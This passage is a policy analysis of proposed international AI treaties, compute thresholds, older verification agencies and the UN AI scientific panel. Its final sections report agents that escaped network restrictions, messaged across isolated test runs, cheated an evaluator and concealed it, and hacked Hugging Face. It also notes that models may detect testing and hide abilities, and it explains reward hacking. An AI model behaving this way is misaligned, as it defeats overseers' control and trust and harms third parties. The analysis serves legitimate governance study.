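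- **Governance:** Auditors would also examine how the developer manages risk and whether its staff take safety seriously. The IAEA does something similar at nuclear plants by reading documents and interviewing employees.

The treaty is conditional because development may continue only while the institutes are convinced that the model poses no unacceptable risk. They may ask the developer for a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risk stays below a set level. Scholefield and colleagues cite the American nuclear regulator's goal of keeping the chance of core damage below one in 10,000 a year. AI testers have no comparable way to calculate risk. The treaty relies mainly on the institutes to judge whether a model is safe enough, but the UK institute has warned that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe.

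A network of national institutes would oversee all this, with no new agency above them. An institute may be able to run the most intrusive tests only on models from its own country, so the members would have to accept one another's results. Britain and Canada might do so easily, but it is much harder to imagine the United States accepting a Chinese institute's verdict on a Chinese model. Scholefield and colleagues suggest that an international institution could carry out inspections to reduce suspicion, but they leave this optional and do not say who would see the test results.

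### One training run under both drafts

Suppose a Japanese company plans to train a model with 5 × 10²³ FLOP, which would take 1,000 chips about two weeks if each performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. Suppose too that the institutes in the conditional treaty have set their threshold at 10²³ FLOP, one of the figures in the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed.

| | November 2025 draft | Conditional treaty |
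|---|---|---|
| Declaration | All training code, all training data and an estimate of the FLOP; later, any changes to the procedure | The computation that the company uses at a cloud provider; a safety case if the institute asks for one |
| Timing | Before the run starts | No fixed time |
| Sender and recipient | Japan reports to the Coalition Technical Body | The cloud provider reports to a designated authority; the company answers to Japan's institute |
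| Approval | An American and a Chinese inspector, both on site and in writing | No advance approval specified |
| Tests | Saved copies of the model during the run, and the final model | The model at set intervals, with a view of its internal workings; also security and management |
| Power to stop the run | Either inspector before it starts; the Technical Body once it is under way | Japan, which must pause it if the institutes find the risk unacceptable |

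Japan would probably object most to the approval rule. A Chinese inspector could refuse a Japanese company's run, and Article IV sets no deadline for the decision and no limits on the grounds for refusal. The inspectors would also check that the code used only approved techniques, so a company with a new training method would have to wait for the Technical Body to add it to the list. But the company's secrets would have some protection, because officials would see the data under supervision, their access would be logged, and inspectors could not take any of it away.

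The draft is less clear if the company wants to improve its model afterwards. Post-training with another 2 × 10²³ FLOP would exceed the lower ceiling, even though the total, 7 × 10²³, is below the threshold for the main ban. The commentary suggests that Scher and colleagues had only older models in mind, but the article covers every post-training run. The article also doesn't specify whether several small runs on the same model count together. If they don't, a developer could keep each run under 10²² FLOP and never have to report any of them.

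The conditional treaty has a simpler gap, which is that it doesn't require developers to declare a run in advance. If the Japanese company owned its chips, no cloud provider would report the run, though the authorities might hear of it through records of chip sales. The institutes could then miss the early intervals at which they are supposed to test. A duty to declare would be easy to add. The run would also have fallen outside the treaty if the institutes had set the threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP, the figure in the European Union's AI Act.

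Neither draft treaty includes a duty to report serious incidents. If either had been in force in July 2026, OpenAI would not have had to tell any international body that its agents had escaped and hacked another company. Scholefield and colleagues want companies to report harm, partly because the evidence could build support for a treaty, but they treat this as preparation for the treaty rather than as one of its provisions.

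Scher and colleagues also outline a lighter reporting duty for the years before a full agreement. The United States and China would exchange confidential annual reports on their most consequential AI systems. The reports would cover each system's purpose, abilities and hardware, and the location and capacity of data centres, but not weights or algorithms. The two governments would also notify each other before large training runs and deployments. They could start this without inspections, but neither would know what the other had left out.

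### Two earlier designs

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed that only a single, highly secure institution be allowed to train models above about 10²⁴ FLOP. Member states would make cloud companies block larger runs elsewhere. The three argued that testing a finished model comes too late, because dangerous abilities can appear during training. All members would share the benefits, beginning with scientific discoveries, but only a smaller group might take part in the most sensitive research. Hausenloy and colleagues conceded that centralising the work could slow safety research, and suggested a network of fewer than ten laboratories as an alternative. Scholefield and colleagues rejected exempting an international laboratory from the rules, so it would face the same audits as a company.

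Andrea Miotti also co-wrote *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023). It has one compute limit that triggers regulation and another that bans training, much like the November 2025 draft.

*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) proposed that states first agree on broad aims and settle the specific duties in later protocols, as they did for climate change. The first protocol, on safety, would sort AI systems into four tiers. Systems with negligible risk would need no common rules, and those with manageable risk would need a licence. Only a joint international laboratory could develop systems in the third tier, and nobody could develop those in the fourth until better safeguards existed.

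Five institutions would run the protocol. A political council would set the tiers, and a scientific commission would assess which systems belong in them. An agency would write standards, monitor compliance and accredit national testers, and it would do the testing itself in countries that had no testers. The other two institutions are the joint laboratory and an adjudicator for disputes.

Because the tiers depend on risk, better algorithms would not make them obsolete. But Cass-Beggs and colleagues admit that methods for measuring the risk are at an early stage. They would use the most cautious reasonable estimate where scientists disagree, so a single credible scientist who rates the risk higher than others do could move a model from the licensed tier to the forbidden one.

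### Is compute a good enough measure?

Critics of compute thresholds, including the researcher Sara Hooker, point out that the link between computation and ability is an observed pattern, not a scientific law. Better data or a better design can make up for less computation. A trained model can also do better by using more computation on each answer, and researchers disagree about whether a threshold should count that computation.

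Scher and colleagues would rather limit abilities directly, but they argue that nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, whereas a developer can estimate the computation in advance. The other possible measures also have problems, according to Scholefield and colleagues. There is no objective measure of data quality, and a model's design is hard to express as a number. The number of parameters (the adjustable values in a model) tends to rise with compute anyway and is harder to monitor.

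That defence is good enough for the conditional treaty, where the threshold determines only which models the institutes examine, and setting it too low wastes time on harmless models. The defence is weaker for a ban, which could stop a harmless run at 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP while inspectors approved a dangerous one at 5 × 10²³. The exact figure matters more for a ban, but only four of the eight proposals that *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares include one, and their bans begin anywhere from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP.

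Any threshold would also become less effective as algorithms improve, because training a given model would take less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take about 1.1 × 10²³ in two years and less than 10²² in four and a quarter. Someone with 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, could then train it in a week without reporting it to anyone. A single advance can also cause a sudden drop. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed about sevenfold by itself.

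Under the conditional treaty, the institutes would keep lowering the threshold. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, whom Scholefield and colleagues cite, think a threshold may need revising as often as every couple of months. Each cut would bring in more developers, and eventually the rule would cover ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues think monitoring those would be morally undesirable even if it were possible.

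So the November 2025 draft would try to stop that progress by restricting research that makes general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train. Where the Technical Body prohibited such work outright, nobody could publish or teach it. Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" but see no other way to keep a compute limit effective. Given their figures, they are right, and anyone who wants a lasting ban on large training runs also has to defend the ban on research.

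Both drafts focus on training, which becomes a problem as existing models improve. *The Closing Window* (2026) builds on the November 2025 draft and would also let people keep running existing models, on the grounds that these are not catastrophically dangerous. Once some models are that dangerous, governments would have to monitor even small clusters of chips that can run them. The July 2026 escape fell well short of a catastrophe, but it involved agents that OpenAI had already built, so a ban on future training would not have prevented it.

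### Defectors and concentrated power

A state outside the agreement could train any AI system it wanted. The United States leads China by only months. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the two countries paused together but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

Members of the treaty would generally refuse to sell AI chips or chip-making equipment to outsiders, and could impose sanctions. As a last resort, any member with credible evidence of a forbidden project could sabotage or bomb the project's hardware, and the other members would agree not to treat this as aggression. A member that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and give up or disable its large chip clusters.

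As with Belfield's chip agreement, the pressure would fall mainly on countries that import their chips and would do much less to restrain the United States or China. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that China has a growing chip industry and that sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme after the country left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. An inspection of a suspected secret site would need the consent of the whole council, so either power could block one on its own soil. Each would depend heavily on its own intelligence services and on technical checks of declared chips. Scher concedes in a talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, that even these checks have limits because harmless and dangerous uses of AI can be hard to tell apart.

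Scholefield and colleagues rely more on rewards, and consider trade and a share in AI's benefits the most promising. These could attract countries that have no AI developers of their own, but they offer little to a government that believes it is winning the AI race.

The other danger is the institution itself, because whoever controls it would control the most capable AI or the right to build it. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse. If a private company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would hold that power, with very little public oversight. They also name safeguards against abuse by governments, such as narrow legal powers, transparency and shared control, but their own draft provides little transparency or shared control. The council would hear complaints about its own members, including about their use of force, and other states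 could not appeal to a court. The vetoes let the United States and China restrain each other but give little protection to anyone else.

A single world laboratory would concentrate power even further. *Taking control* (2023), another proposal for MAGIC, presents the consortium as a means of democratic oversight, but also calls for closed facilities, an isolated network and strict limits on access. These measures would make the laboratory very hard for outsiders to oversee.

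The conditional treaty spreads power among national institutes and leaves enforcement to states. That reduces the risk of abuse, but if the American and Chinese institutes reached opposite verdicts on a model, nobody would have the authority to decide between them. Cass-Beggs and colleagues do propose an adjudicator for disputes between states, but it could only recommend penalties, and the political council would decide whether to impose them.

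## The record of older international agencies

Most proposals for an AI monitoring body cite an existing agency as a precedent, usually the IAEA. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) tests such arguments by comparing five agreements on technologies with both civilian and military uses. It covers nuclear safeguards, chemical weapons, biological weapons, export controls and the START treaties, which limited American and Russian nuclear arsenals. For each agreement, it describes the purpose, powers and decision-making process, and a case in which a state broke the rules or was accused of doing so.

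The main conclusion of the five case studies is that an agreement needs strong verification. The best evidence is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined it and ran a secret weapons programme with more than 50,000 staff until 1991, and Western governments learned how large the programme was only from defectors. But an Iranian opposition group, not inspectors, exposed Iran's secret nuclear programme in 2002, and the IAEA confirmed the violation afterwards. The five cases also cannot show how often inspection deters cheating, because a state that decides not to cheat leaves no record of the decision. They are better evidence of how each system works and where it fails. They leave out ICAO and FATF, which audit governments instead of sites.

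### How the IAEA accounts for nuclear material

A state without nuclear weapons that joins the Non-Proliferation Treaty must accept safeguards on all nuclear material in its peaceful activities. The model for these agreements is the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972). It sets out four main steps:

1. **The state declares what it has.** It sends an initial report on all its nuclear material within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect. It also describes the design of each facility, and does so before any material enters a new one.
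2. **The state reports changes.** Each monthly report is due within 30 days of the month's end. If an incident suggests that material may be missing, the state must send a special report without delay.
3. **Inspectors check the reports.** They compare them with the plant's records, take their own measurements and attach seals. They usually give between a day and a week's notice, depending on the material, but some routine visits can be unannounced.
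4. **The agency balances the books.** Suppose a plant starts with 100 kg of enriched uranium, receives 20 kg and ships 15 kg. It should have 105 kg left. If inspectors measure 104.6 kg, then 0.4 kg is unaccounted for, and the agency must judge whether measurement error could explain the gap.

IAEA inspectors have less freedom than the phrase "IAEA for AI" suggests. On routine visits they may enter only agreed points in a facility, and the state must agree before they go anywhere else. The state can also reject individual inspectors. At a reactor, the model agreement caps routine inspection at one sixth of an inspector's working year, or 50 days.

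This system is good at noticing when declared material goes missing but poor at finding undeclared plants. Iraq had a full safeguards agreement when it ran a secret weapons programme. According to the IAEA, its board responded in May 1997 by approving a model protocol to extend the agency's legal authority so that it could also look for undeclared material and activities. An AI body that only received declarations of training runs would have the weakness that Iraq exposed. Its founders could avoid a 25-year delay by giving the body the right to follow up outside information from the start.

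The agency's Board of Governors has 35 members. Under the statute, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), the outgoing board gives some seats, currently 13, to the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, while making sure that every region has at least one. All the member states together elect the other 22 by regional quota. Each board member has one vote, a simple majority settles most questions, and nobody has a veto.

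If inspectors find a violation, they report it to the Director General, who passes the report to the board. The board calls on the state to correct the violation and informs all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. It can also cut off the agency's technical help and ask for the return of equipment. Only the Security Council can authorise force or impose sanctions that bind every country. Under the model agreement, the board may also report a state when the agency cannot verify that no material has gone missing, so a government can't protect itself by keeping the inspectors out.

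The case of Iran illustrates the whole procedure and its limits. In June 2025 the board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement (UK government, 2025). Israel and the United States then attacked the country, and inspectors lost access to key sites. The agency told its board that it had stopped all fieldwork in Iran in February 2026 because of the war, and that by June it had returned to only one power plant (IAEA, 2026). On 9 September 2026 the board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years (Gauquelin and Zappei, 2026). The vote was 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions. Russia, China and Niger voted against the referral (Al-Monitor, 2026).

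The board reached a formal finding against the wishes of two great powers. The November 2025 draft treaty on superintelligence would let either the United States or China block its council from doing the same. Reserved seats without vetoes would be a better model for AI. But the case was not referred to the Security Council until 15 months after the finding, and Russia and China can still veto any action there.

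The "cannot verify" rule would also suit AI. A monitoring body could report that a company had not let it check a declaration, without having to prove that the company was hiding a dangerous model.

### How the OPCW inspects private industry

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) is a closer precedent in one respect, because private companies own most of the plants it inspects. It enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and has 193 members. A 41-member council oversees its work, and some of each region's seats go to the countries with the most advanced chemical industries. Companies have no seats. They submit declarations to a national authority, which sends them to the OPCW.

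The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026) describes how this works in Britain. The law obliges companies, universities and individuals that handle certain toxic chemicals to supply information and admit OPCW inspectors. The national authority contacts about 350 organisations a year. Their duties depend on the chemical:

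- **Nerve agents, blister agents and similar substances** require a licence, and a country may hold no more than one tonne of them in total.
- **Chemicals with more industrial uses** fall into two further groups, for which companies report quantities produced or traded and, in one group, also quantities processed or consumed.
- **Ordinary organic chemicals** count only if a site makes more than 200 tonnes a year, or 30 tonnes if they contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine.

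Britain must declare the past year's activities within 90 days of the year's end. For the listed chemicals, it must also declare what companies expect to do next year, 60 or 90 days before that year begins. AI proposals could copy this second requirement. If companies had to declare planned training runs, testers would have time to prepare, and a large undeclared run would stand out. Declarations would have to be much more frequent, though, because a company can build a large data centre in four months.

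Inspectors visit only a few of the declared sites. In 2025, 66 British organisations declared that they made ordinary organic chemicals, and the OPCW carried out three inspections of such sites, taking samples at one. India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention (2024) explains that inspectors check only that the declaration is accurate and that the plant is not making any of the most dangerous chemicals. They do not need to know why a product is better than a competitor's.

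Fear of industrial espionage nevertheless shaped the treaty. Greco (1991), in *The Protection of Confidential Information under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*, was already examining the problem while diplomats were negotiating the text. The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded that some conflict between verification and trade secrets was unavoidable, but that companies could reduce the risk by preparing for inspections. The rules that negotiators settled on are in the OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*:

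- Inspectors may ask only for information they need, and may not record anything unrelated that they happen to see.
- The host government can point out equipment, documents or areas that are sensitive and irrelevant to the inspection. It must still show that the site complies.
- Sensitive plans and photographs can stay under lock and key at the plant.
- An inspection report contains only facts that bear on compliance.
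- Staff sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave.

If a secret leaks, the Director-General can punish the employee and, in serious cases, waive their immunity from prosecution. The organisation itself is not liable. AI companies would probably demand better terms, because someone could use a few hard drives to steal a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. The harder problem is that AI inspectors have broader questions than chemical inspectors do. A chemist can test a sample for a nerve agent without learning the recipe for the plant's main product, but someone who wants to know how a model might misbehave may need to see what its developer most wants to protect.

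Good tests are also of little use without access to the sites. Syria joined the convention in 2013 but went on using chemical weapons. OPCW staff spent 11 years finding gaps and contradictions in its declaration, according to the OPCW's *Annual UNSG Report on Measures to Prevent Terrorists* (2026). Member states suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021, but Russia shielded it at the Security Council. The inspectors could investigate properly only after the Assad government fell and the new authorities let them visit undeclared sites. The inspectors had been right to doubt the declaration, since the OPCW (2026) reported that one sample tested positive for a chemical warfare agent in August 2025 and that samples from another site showed signs of nerve agents.

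### How ICAO and FATF audit governments

ICAO examines whether each country's authorities can oversee aviation safety, and does not inspect aircraft itself. Trager, Harack and colleagues would take the same approach to AI. ICAO's auditors use a standard set of questions in eight areas, including pilot licensing, airworthiness and accident investigation. If the auditors can't find enough evidence that a country meets a requirement, they mark the question "not satisfactory" and the country's score falls. Afterwards the country submits evidence of improvements, and ICAO checks it remotely or sends another team.

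ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach* gives countries an average score of 68.67% for safety oversight from 2022 to 2024. Accident investigation was the weakest area, at 56.05%. Countries also did badly at resolving known safety problems (57.14%). These results are a reason to worry about having an AI body rely on national regulators, because aviation regulators have had decades of practice and oversee a much more stable technology.

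ICAO reports that by January 2025 it had carried out audit activities in 187 member states, or 97% of those responsible for safety oversight. Few AI initiatives come close to that coverage. ICAO may have reached so many countries partly because its audits do little to offend national pride, since every country answers the same questions and inspectors don't search for hidden aircraft. Countries can still put off an awkward visit. In the same three years, ICAO carried out almost 100 activities and postponed ten at the request of the country concerned.

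When an audit reveals a serious problem, ICAO issues a "significant safety concern". Thailand received one after it met only 21 of 100 criteria and failed to adequately fix the shortcomings, according to Payload Asia's *ICAO officially issues an SSC against Thailand*. ICAO cannot ground a country's airlines, but other governments can respond by restricting those airlines' flights.

A clean result can be misleading too. The Air Current reported that ICAO found no significant safety concerns when it audited the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). At the time, American lawmakers were criticising the FAA's oversight of the aircraft manufacturer Boeing. An AI body that certified governments could be misled in the same way, so it would need a way to check a few developers directly.

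Since 2013, ICAO has monitored countries continuously through an online system. Before that, it audited them in cycles of several years. Continuous monitoring would be worth doing from the beginning in an AI body, because a report several years old would describe models that nobody uses any more.

The G7 countries created FATF in 1989, without a treaty, to fight money laundering. It now works with nine regional bodies that apply its standards to countries that are not members. This gives it a wide reach, but most of the countries it judges have no vote on the rules. An AI body that began with a few like-minded governments could grow in the same way, and would face the same complaint about legitimacy.

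FATF members evaluate one another. At its meeting in June 2026, FATF adopted reports on Canada and Türkiye that judged whether each country complied with its recommendations and whether the country's measures worked (FATF, 2026). Each country then receives a list of reforms with deadlines. AI evaluators should also assess compliance and effectiveness separately, since a company can follow its safety policy fully and still release a dangerous model.

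FATF puts pressure on weak performers by publishing two lists. Countries on the "grey list" have promised to carry out an action plan, and FATF monitors their progress. FATF does not ask other countries to apply extra checks to them (*Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring*, 2026), though banks and investors can draw their own conclusions from the list. For countries on the "black list", FATF asks all governments to require closer scrutiny of transactions and, in the worst cases, to take countermeasures (FATF, 2025).

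Countries have responded to being listed. Digital Policy Alert's *FATF released updated list of jurisdictions under increased monitoring* (2025) records that Burkina Faso, Mozambique, Nigeria and South Africa left the grey list in October 2025 after completing the required measures. Their removal shows that listing can change laws and procedures, but not that it reduces money laundering. The effect of listing also depends on how much a country needs foreign banks. The nearest equivalent in AI would be access to chips and cloud computing, so a public list, like Belfield's chip agreement, would put little pressure on the United States.

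### The years from proposal to inspection

| Agency | Starting point | First working checks | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | President Eisenhower's proposal, 1953 | First inspections in the early 1960s; model for inspecting all of a country's civilian material, 1972 | Almost 10 for the first inspections, 19 for the model |
| OPCW | Draft treaty under negotiation by 1991 | Inspections from 1997 | At least 6 |
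| ICAO | Founded in 1944 | Audit programme set up in 1999 | 55 |
| FATF | Founded in 1989 | First evaluations of members in the early 1990s | A few |

FATF started quickly because it had few members at first and no treaty to ratify. The OPCW took longer to create, but it carried out ten inspections in Britain alone in the year the convention took effect. Negotiators had already written detailed rules for declarations and visits, so inspectors could begin work almost at once. Governments that are not ready to sign an AI treaty could prepare by agreeing now on forms, secrecy rules and inspection methods.

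Even six years is a long time in AI. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and by the end of 2026 AI agents were breaking into well-defended computer networks without human help. An agency that took as long to set up as the OPCW would need rules that did not depend on the technology that existed when negotiations began.

### Where the analogies fail

Nuclear accounting works because a kilogram of uranium can be in only one place, so a theft leaves a shortfall in the inventory. When someone copies an AI model, the original stays where it was and no inventory shows a loss. The method could still track the hardware, but not the model itself.

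The OPCW already inspects privately owned chemical plants, which suggests that private ownership is a smaller obstacle to monitoring AI than critics claim. AI differs more in who has the expertise, because many of the people who best understand frontier models work for AI companies, while plenty of chemists outside industry can identify a nerve agent. Wasil and colleagues think an AI body will need strong technical staff and may not attract them if it only polices others, so they suggest that it also do some constructive research.

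Measurement is a more serious difficulty. The IAEA can state how much uranium is missing and how accurate that figure is. Nobody can do the same for a model's ability to help build a weapon, and a tester who finds no such ability may have asked the wrong questions. An AI evaluation is therefore more like an ICAO audit, in which experts judge whether there is enough evidence that a system is safe. Expert judgment is credible evidence, but governments will find it easier to dispute than a laboratory result.

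Some international agreements have struggled to keep up with rapid technological change. Wasil and colleagues note that hypersonic weapons posed problems for the New START treaty, as synthetic biology did for the Biological Weapons Convention. They also warn that agreements requiring consensus can become deadlocked. Russia has used its position in the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control group, to block updates to the list of controlled goods, and the other members have no procedure for expelling it. An AI agreement that required a unanimous vote to change its compute thresholds would soon face the same problem.

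Advocates of an "IAEA for AI" often overlook that the IAEA's safeguards are compulsory only for states without nuclear weapons. The recognised nuclear powers, including the United States and China, accept only the safeguards they choose. These two countries lead in AI, so a body that could not inspect them would miss most of the important AI development.

The START treaties are a better precedent because Washington and Moscow inspected each other. Those inspections lasted for decades, and the two sides resolved early disputes through a joint commission. But Russia halted the inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation six months later, citing Western support for Ukraine. An American-Chinese arrangement could collapse just as quickly in a crisis over Taiwan.

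Vadim Kozyulin, a senior researcher at the Russian Foreign Ministry's Diplomatic Academy, thinks an AI counterpart to the IAEA is unlikely. He argued in October 2026 that anyone calling for a comprehensive ban must explain how to verify it, which he considers practically impossible. Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026) gives his reasons: advanced projects may be secret, and AI has a vast number of users, spreads quickly, has both military and civilian uses, and can become part of many other systems. He also expects the Pentagon's attitude to matter.

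Belfield gives the usual reply that frontier training needs too much equipment to hide, so inspectors can count the chips and visit the buildings. Wasil and colleagues mention visits to data centres as one option, along with hardware that would alert an international authority to unauthorised code. That reply answers Kozyulin's objection for large training runs, but not the points about users and spread, because a chip count shows how much computing a company has but not what the company, or someone who has copied its model, is doing with it.

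The reply also becomes weaker as dangerous models need less hardware. Once a few ordinary servers are enough, the better comparison is biology, where small laboratories can do dangerous work. In 2001 the United States rejected a plan to verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention, partly because a country could still have hidden a weapons programme in facilities it did not have to declare.

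## Scientific panels now at work

The UN's scientific panel on AI published its first report ten months after the General Assembly created it, whereas the older agencies took years to begin their inspections and audits. The panel could move that quickly partly because its members review what others have found and tell governments what the evidence supports, rather than inspecting anyone themselves. The *International AI Safety Report*, an older project outside the UN, works in much the same way. Both depend heavily on what AI companies choose to disclose. The UN panel's brief on the Hugging Face incident is the best example so far of how much scientists can learn from voluntary disclosures.

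### How the UN chose its scientists

The founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), gives the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. It sets out how to choose them:

1. The Secretary-General publishes an open call for candidates, with criteria. Governments may nominate people, and the Secretary-General must give their nominations due consideration.
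2. Candidates disclose any financial, professional or personal interests that could affect their impartiality. Those who join the panel must keep their disclosures up to date.
3. The Secretary-General recommends a list of 40, balanced by region and gender, and the General Assembly appoints them.

No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees cannot join. The panel elects two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country.

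The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote on 26 August 2025 and appointed the panel's members in February 2026. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* describes the appointments as the launch of the first global scientific body dedicated to assessing AI's impact. Neither decision committed any government to accept the panel's findings.

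The *Preliminary Report* of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) lists 40 members from 37 countries. Eight members are from Africa. The United States, China and Germany have two each, the maximum. The United States and China together have 90% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, by the panel's figures, but hold only four of the seats. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, who is Canadian, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines.

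The resolution would allow two employees of the same AI company to sit on the panel. It relies on disclosure to deal with such conflicts of interest but does not require anyone to publish the disclosures, although it does require the UN to publish donations. A public register of members' interests would cost little and would help members respond to accusations of favouring a company or a government.

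Once appointed, members promise not to take instructions from any government or other source. The staff who help with drafting answer to the panel on questions of content. The panel's funding protects its independence less well. The resolution asks the UN to support the panel from existing resources and invites donations, which have so far come from Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic body. The General Assembly may also reconsider the panel's terms in the session that starts in September 2027. Although the panel's first brief was not timid, its partial reliance on donations and the early review give it some reason not to offend governments.

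### What the panel may study

The resolution limits the panel to "synthesizing and analysing existing research". Members can form working groups and consult outside experts informally, but they cannot demand documents, question a company's staff or test a model. They must write a summary report each year that is relevant to policy but does not prescribe it, and they can add briefs on particular subjects. They present the annual report at the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and the co-chairs discuss the panel's work with the General Assembly up to twice a year.

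The panel's mandate excludes military AI, and the panel has also applied this limit to military aspects of the malicious use of chemistry and biology. If a defence ministry's hacking agent escaped into civilian networks, the panel could probably describe the damage to hospitals and banks but could not examine the ministry's conduct, even if the agent ran on the same model as a commercial product.

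### The first report

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) wrote its *Preliminary Report* in the three months after its first meeting in March 2026, over one three-day gathering and more than 60 online meetings. It released the report on 1 July and announced a first comprehensive report for 2027. Besides frontier AI, the *Preliminary Report* covers topics such as health, schools, jobs, child safety and the thousands of languages that AI models handle badly. It represents a broad consensus, but no member has to endorse every point.

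The panel found that AI companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, and that government experts mainly see the results the companies choose to share. It concluded that assurance of safety depends largely on the developers' goodwill. It also found that most governments, even in advanced economies, lack the technical staff to keep up.

Better access would not solve everything, because the tests themselves have problems. Some models can recognise that they are being tested, and could then hide what they can do. Tests also become less useful as models improve, because once several models score close to 100%, a test can no longer show which is the most capable. The best score on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026.

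The panel wants testers to examine the whole system that people use, including the model, its tools, its surroundings and its users. A monitoring body whose evaluation mandate gave it only a copy of a model would learn little about what hundreds of agents running on that model might do with a network connection and a way to message one another.

There is less evidence on institutions. The panel counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, from laws to company codes, and found that hardly anyone measures whether they work. It still called a UN-based platform for talks among developers, governments and scientists "one promising option". That is close to a recommendation, and it comes from a panel that is itself a UN body with a UN secretariat.

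### What the panel found about the Hugging Face incident

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released its first brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, on 21 September 2026 as an advance version that it may still revise. The brief's summary covers May to July 2026, when OpenAI was training and testing agents on cybersecurity tasks. No human directed the individual steps the agents took. They got around restrictions on their network access and exchanged messages between test runs that OpenAI had meant to keep separate. They also cheated an evaluator, tried to hide it, and broke into parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems.

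The panel treats this as a case of misalignment, in which an AI system pursues a goal that conflicts with what people intended. Reward hacking is one way misalignment can arise. Training rewards an agent for scoring well, so the agent may learn to get the score without doing the task. For example, an agent that must break into a practice server might look for a file containing the answers instead. In reward tampering, the agent would interfere with the scoring itself.

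In the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio said that three conditions researchers had long warned could lead to a loss of control had now come together "in a real system, not a laboratory": a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. The press release draws two lessons. The more obvious one is that OpenAI neglected basic cybersecurity, which better network security would address. The more worrying one, which it would not address, is that current training methods can produce agents that adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do.

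The panel did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is. It argued that stopping these agents does not show that people could stop more capable ones. That is correct, but it leaves open whether people could.

The panel eventually drew on disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, on wider research, and on an investigation by METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. None of its evidence came from its own inspection of OpenAI. Little information was available at first. According to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026), OpenAI promised on 24 July to publish a technical report once its internal review was complete, but gave no date. Its president, Greg Brockman, had avoided journalists' questions the day before.

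METR had the access that the panel lacked. Two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. OpenAI could redact their findings. METR stated that, apart from the cases it noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Pacifici, 2026) reproduced that statement on 30 August, and the panel published its brief about three weeks later.

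Forty scientists with no right of access produced a detailed assessment within about two months of the incident becoming public. That is impressive, but it helped that the agents had attacked another company, which had its own reasons to speak, and that OpenAI let outsiders in. If the agents had broken only into OpenAI's systems and OpenAI had kept quiet, the panel would have had nothing to assess.

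### Misalignment or corporate misconduct?

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, argue that the panel chose the wrong subject for its first brief and misinterpreted it. In their view, the incident was a familiar failure of secure design and company oversight that happened to involve agents. They say the agents did what OpenAI had built them to do, because a harmful shortcut is the logical route when developers set a fixed goal, remove the legitimate ways to reach it and enforce the rules weakly. They also criticise the panel as opaque.

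Tucker and colleagues are right about some of the wording. The panel explains that it uses words such as "goal" and "cheat" only as shorthand for behaviour, but it also writes that agents "willingly took the risk" of earning no reward to benefit the group. The agents had called this a "sacrifice" in their messages. A message shows what an agent wrote, but it is much weaker evidence of why the agent acted. Tucker and colleagues also object to sentences in which "agent activity" causes a system to fail, because this wording draws attention away from the people who gave the agents access.

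Their main argument is less convincing. OpenAI did not want its agents to attack Hugging Face, so explaining how goals, missing options and weak rules led them to do it comes close to describing misalignment. The two explanations are compatible, since careless security made the attack possible and something about the agents' training made them attempt it.

Tucker and colleagues would also rather hold companies liable than look for technical fixes. The panel mentions liability as one way to make those responsible bear the costs, but points out that it is hard to prove what caused an AI accident, establish what reasonable care would have been, or recover losses larger than a company can pay. Whoever is right, a court would need a reliable record of what happened, so an incident report should cover both the agents' actions and the company's decisions, such as who approved the network access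 and who was supposed to be monitoring the agents.

### The International AI Safety Report

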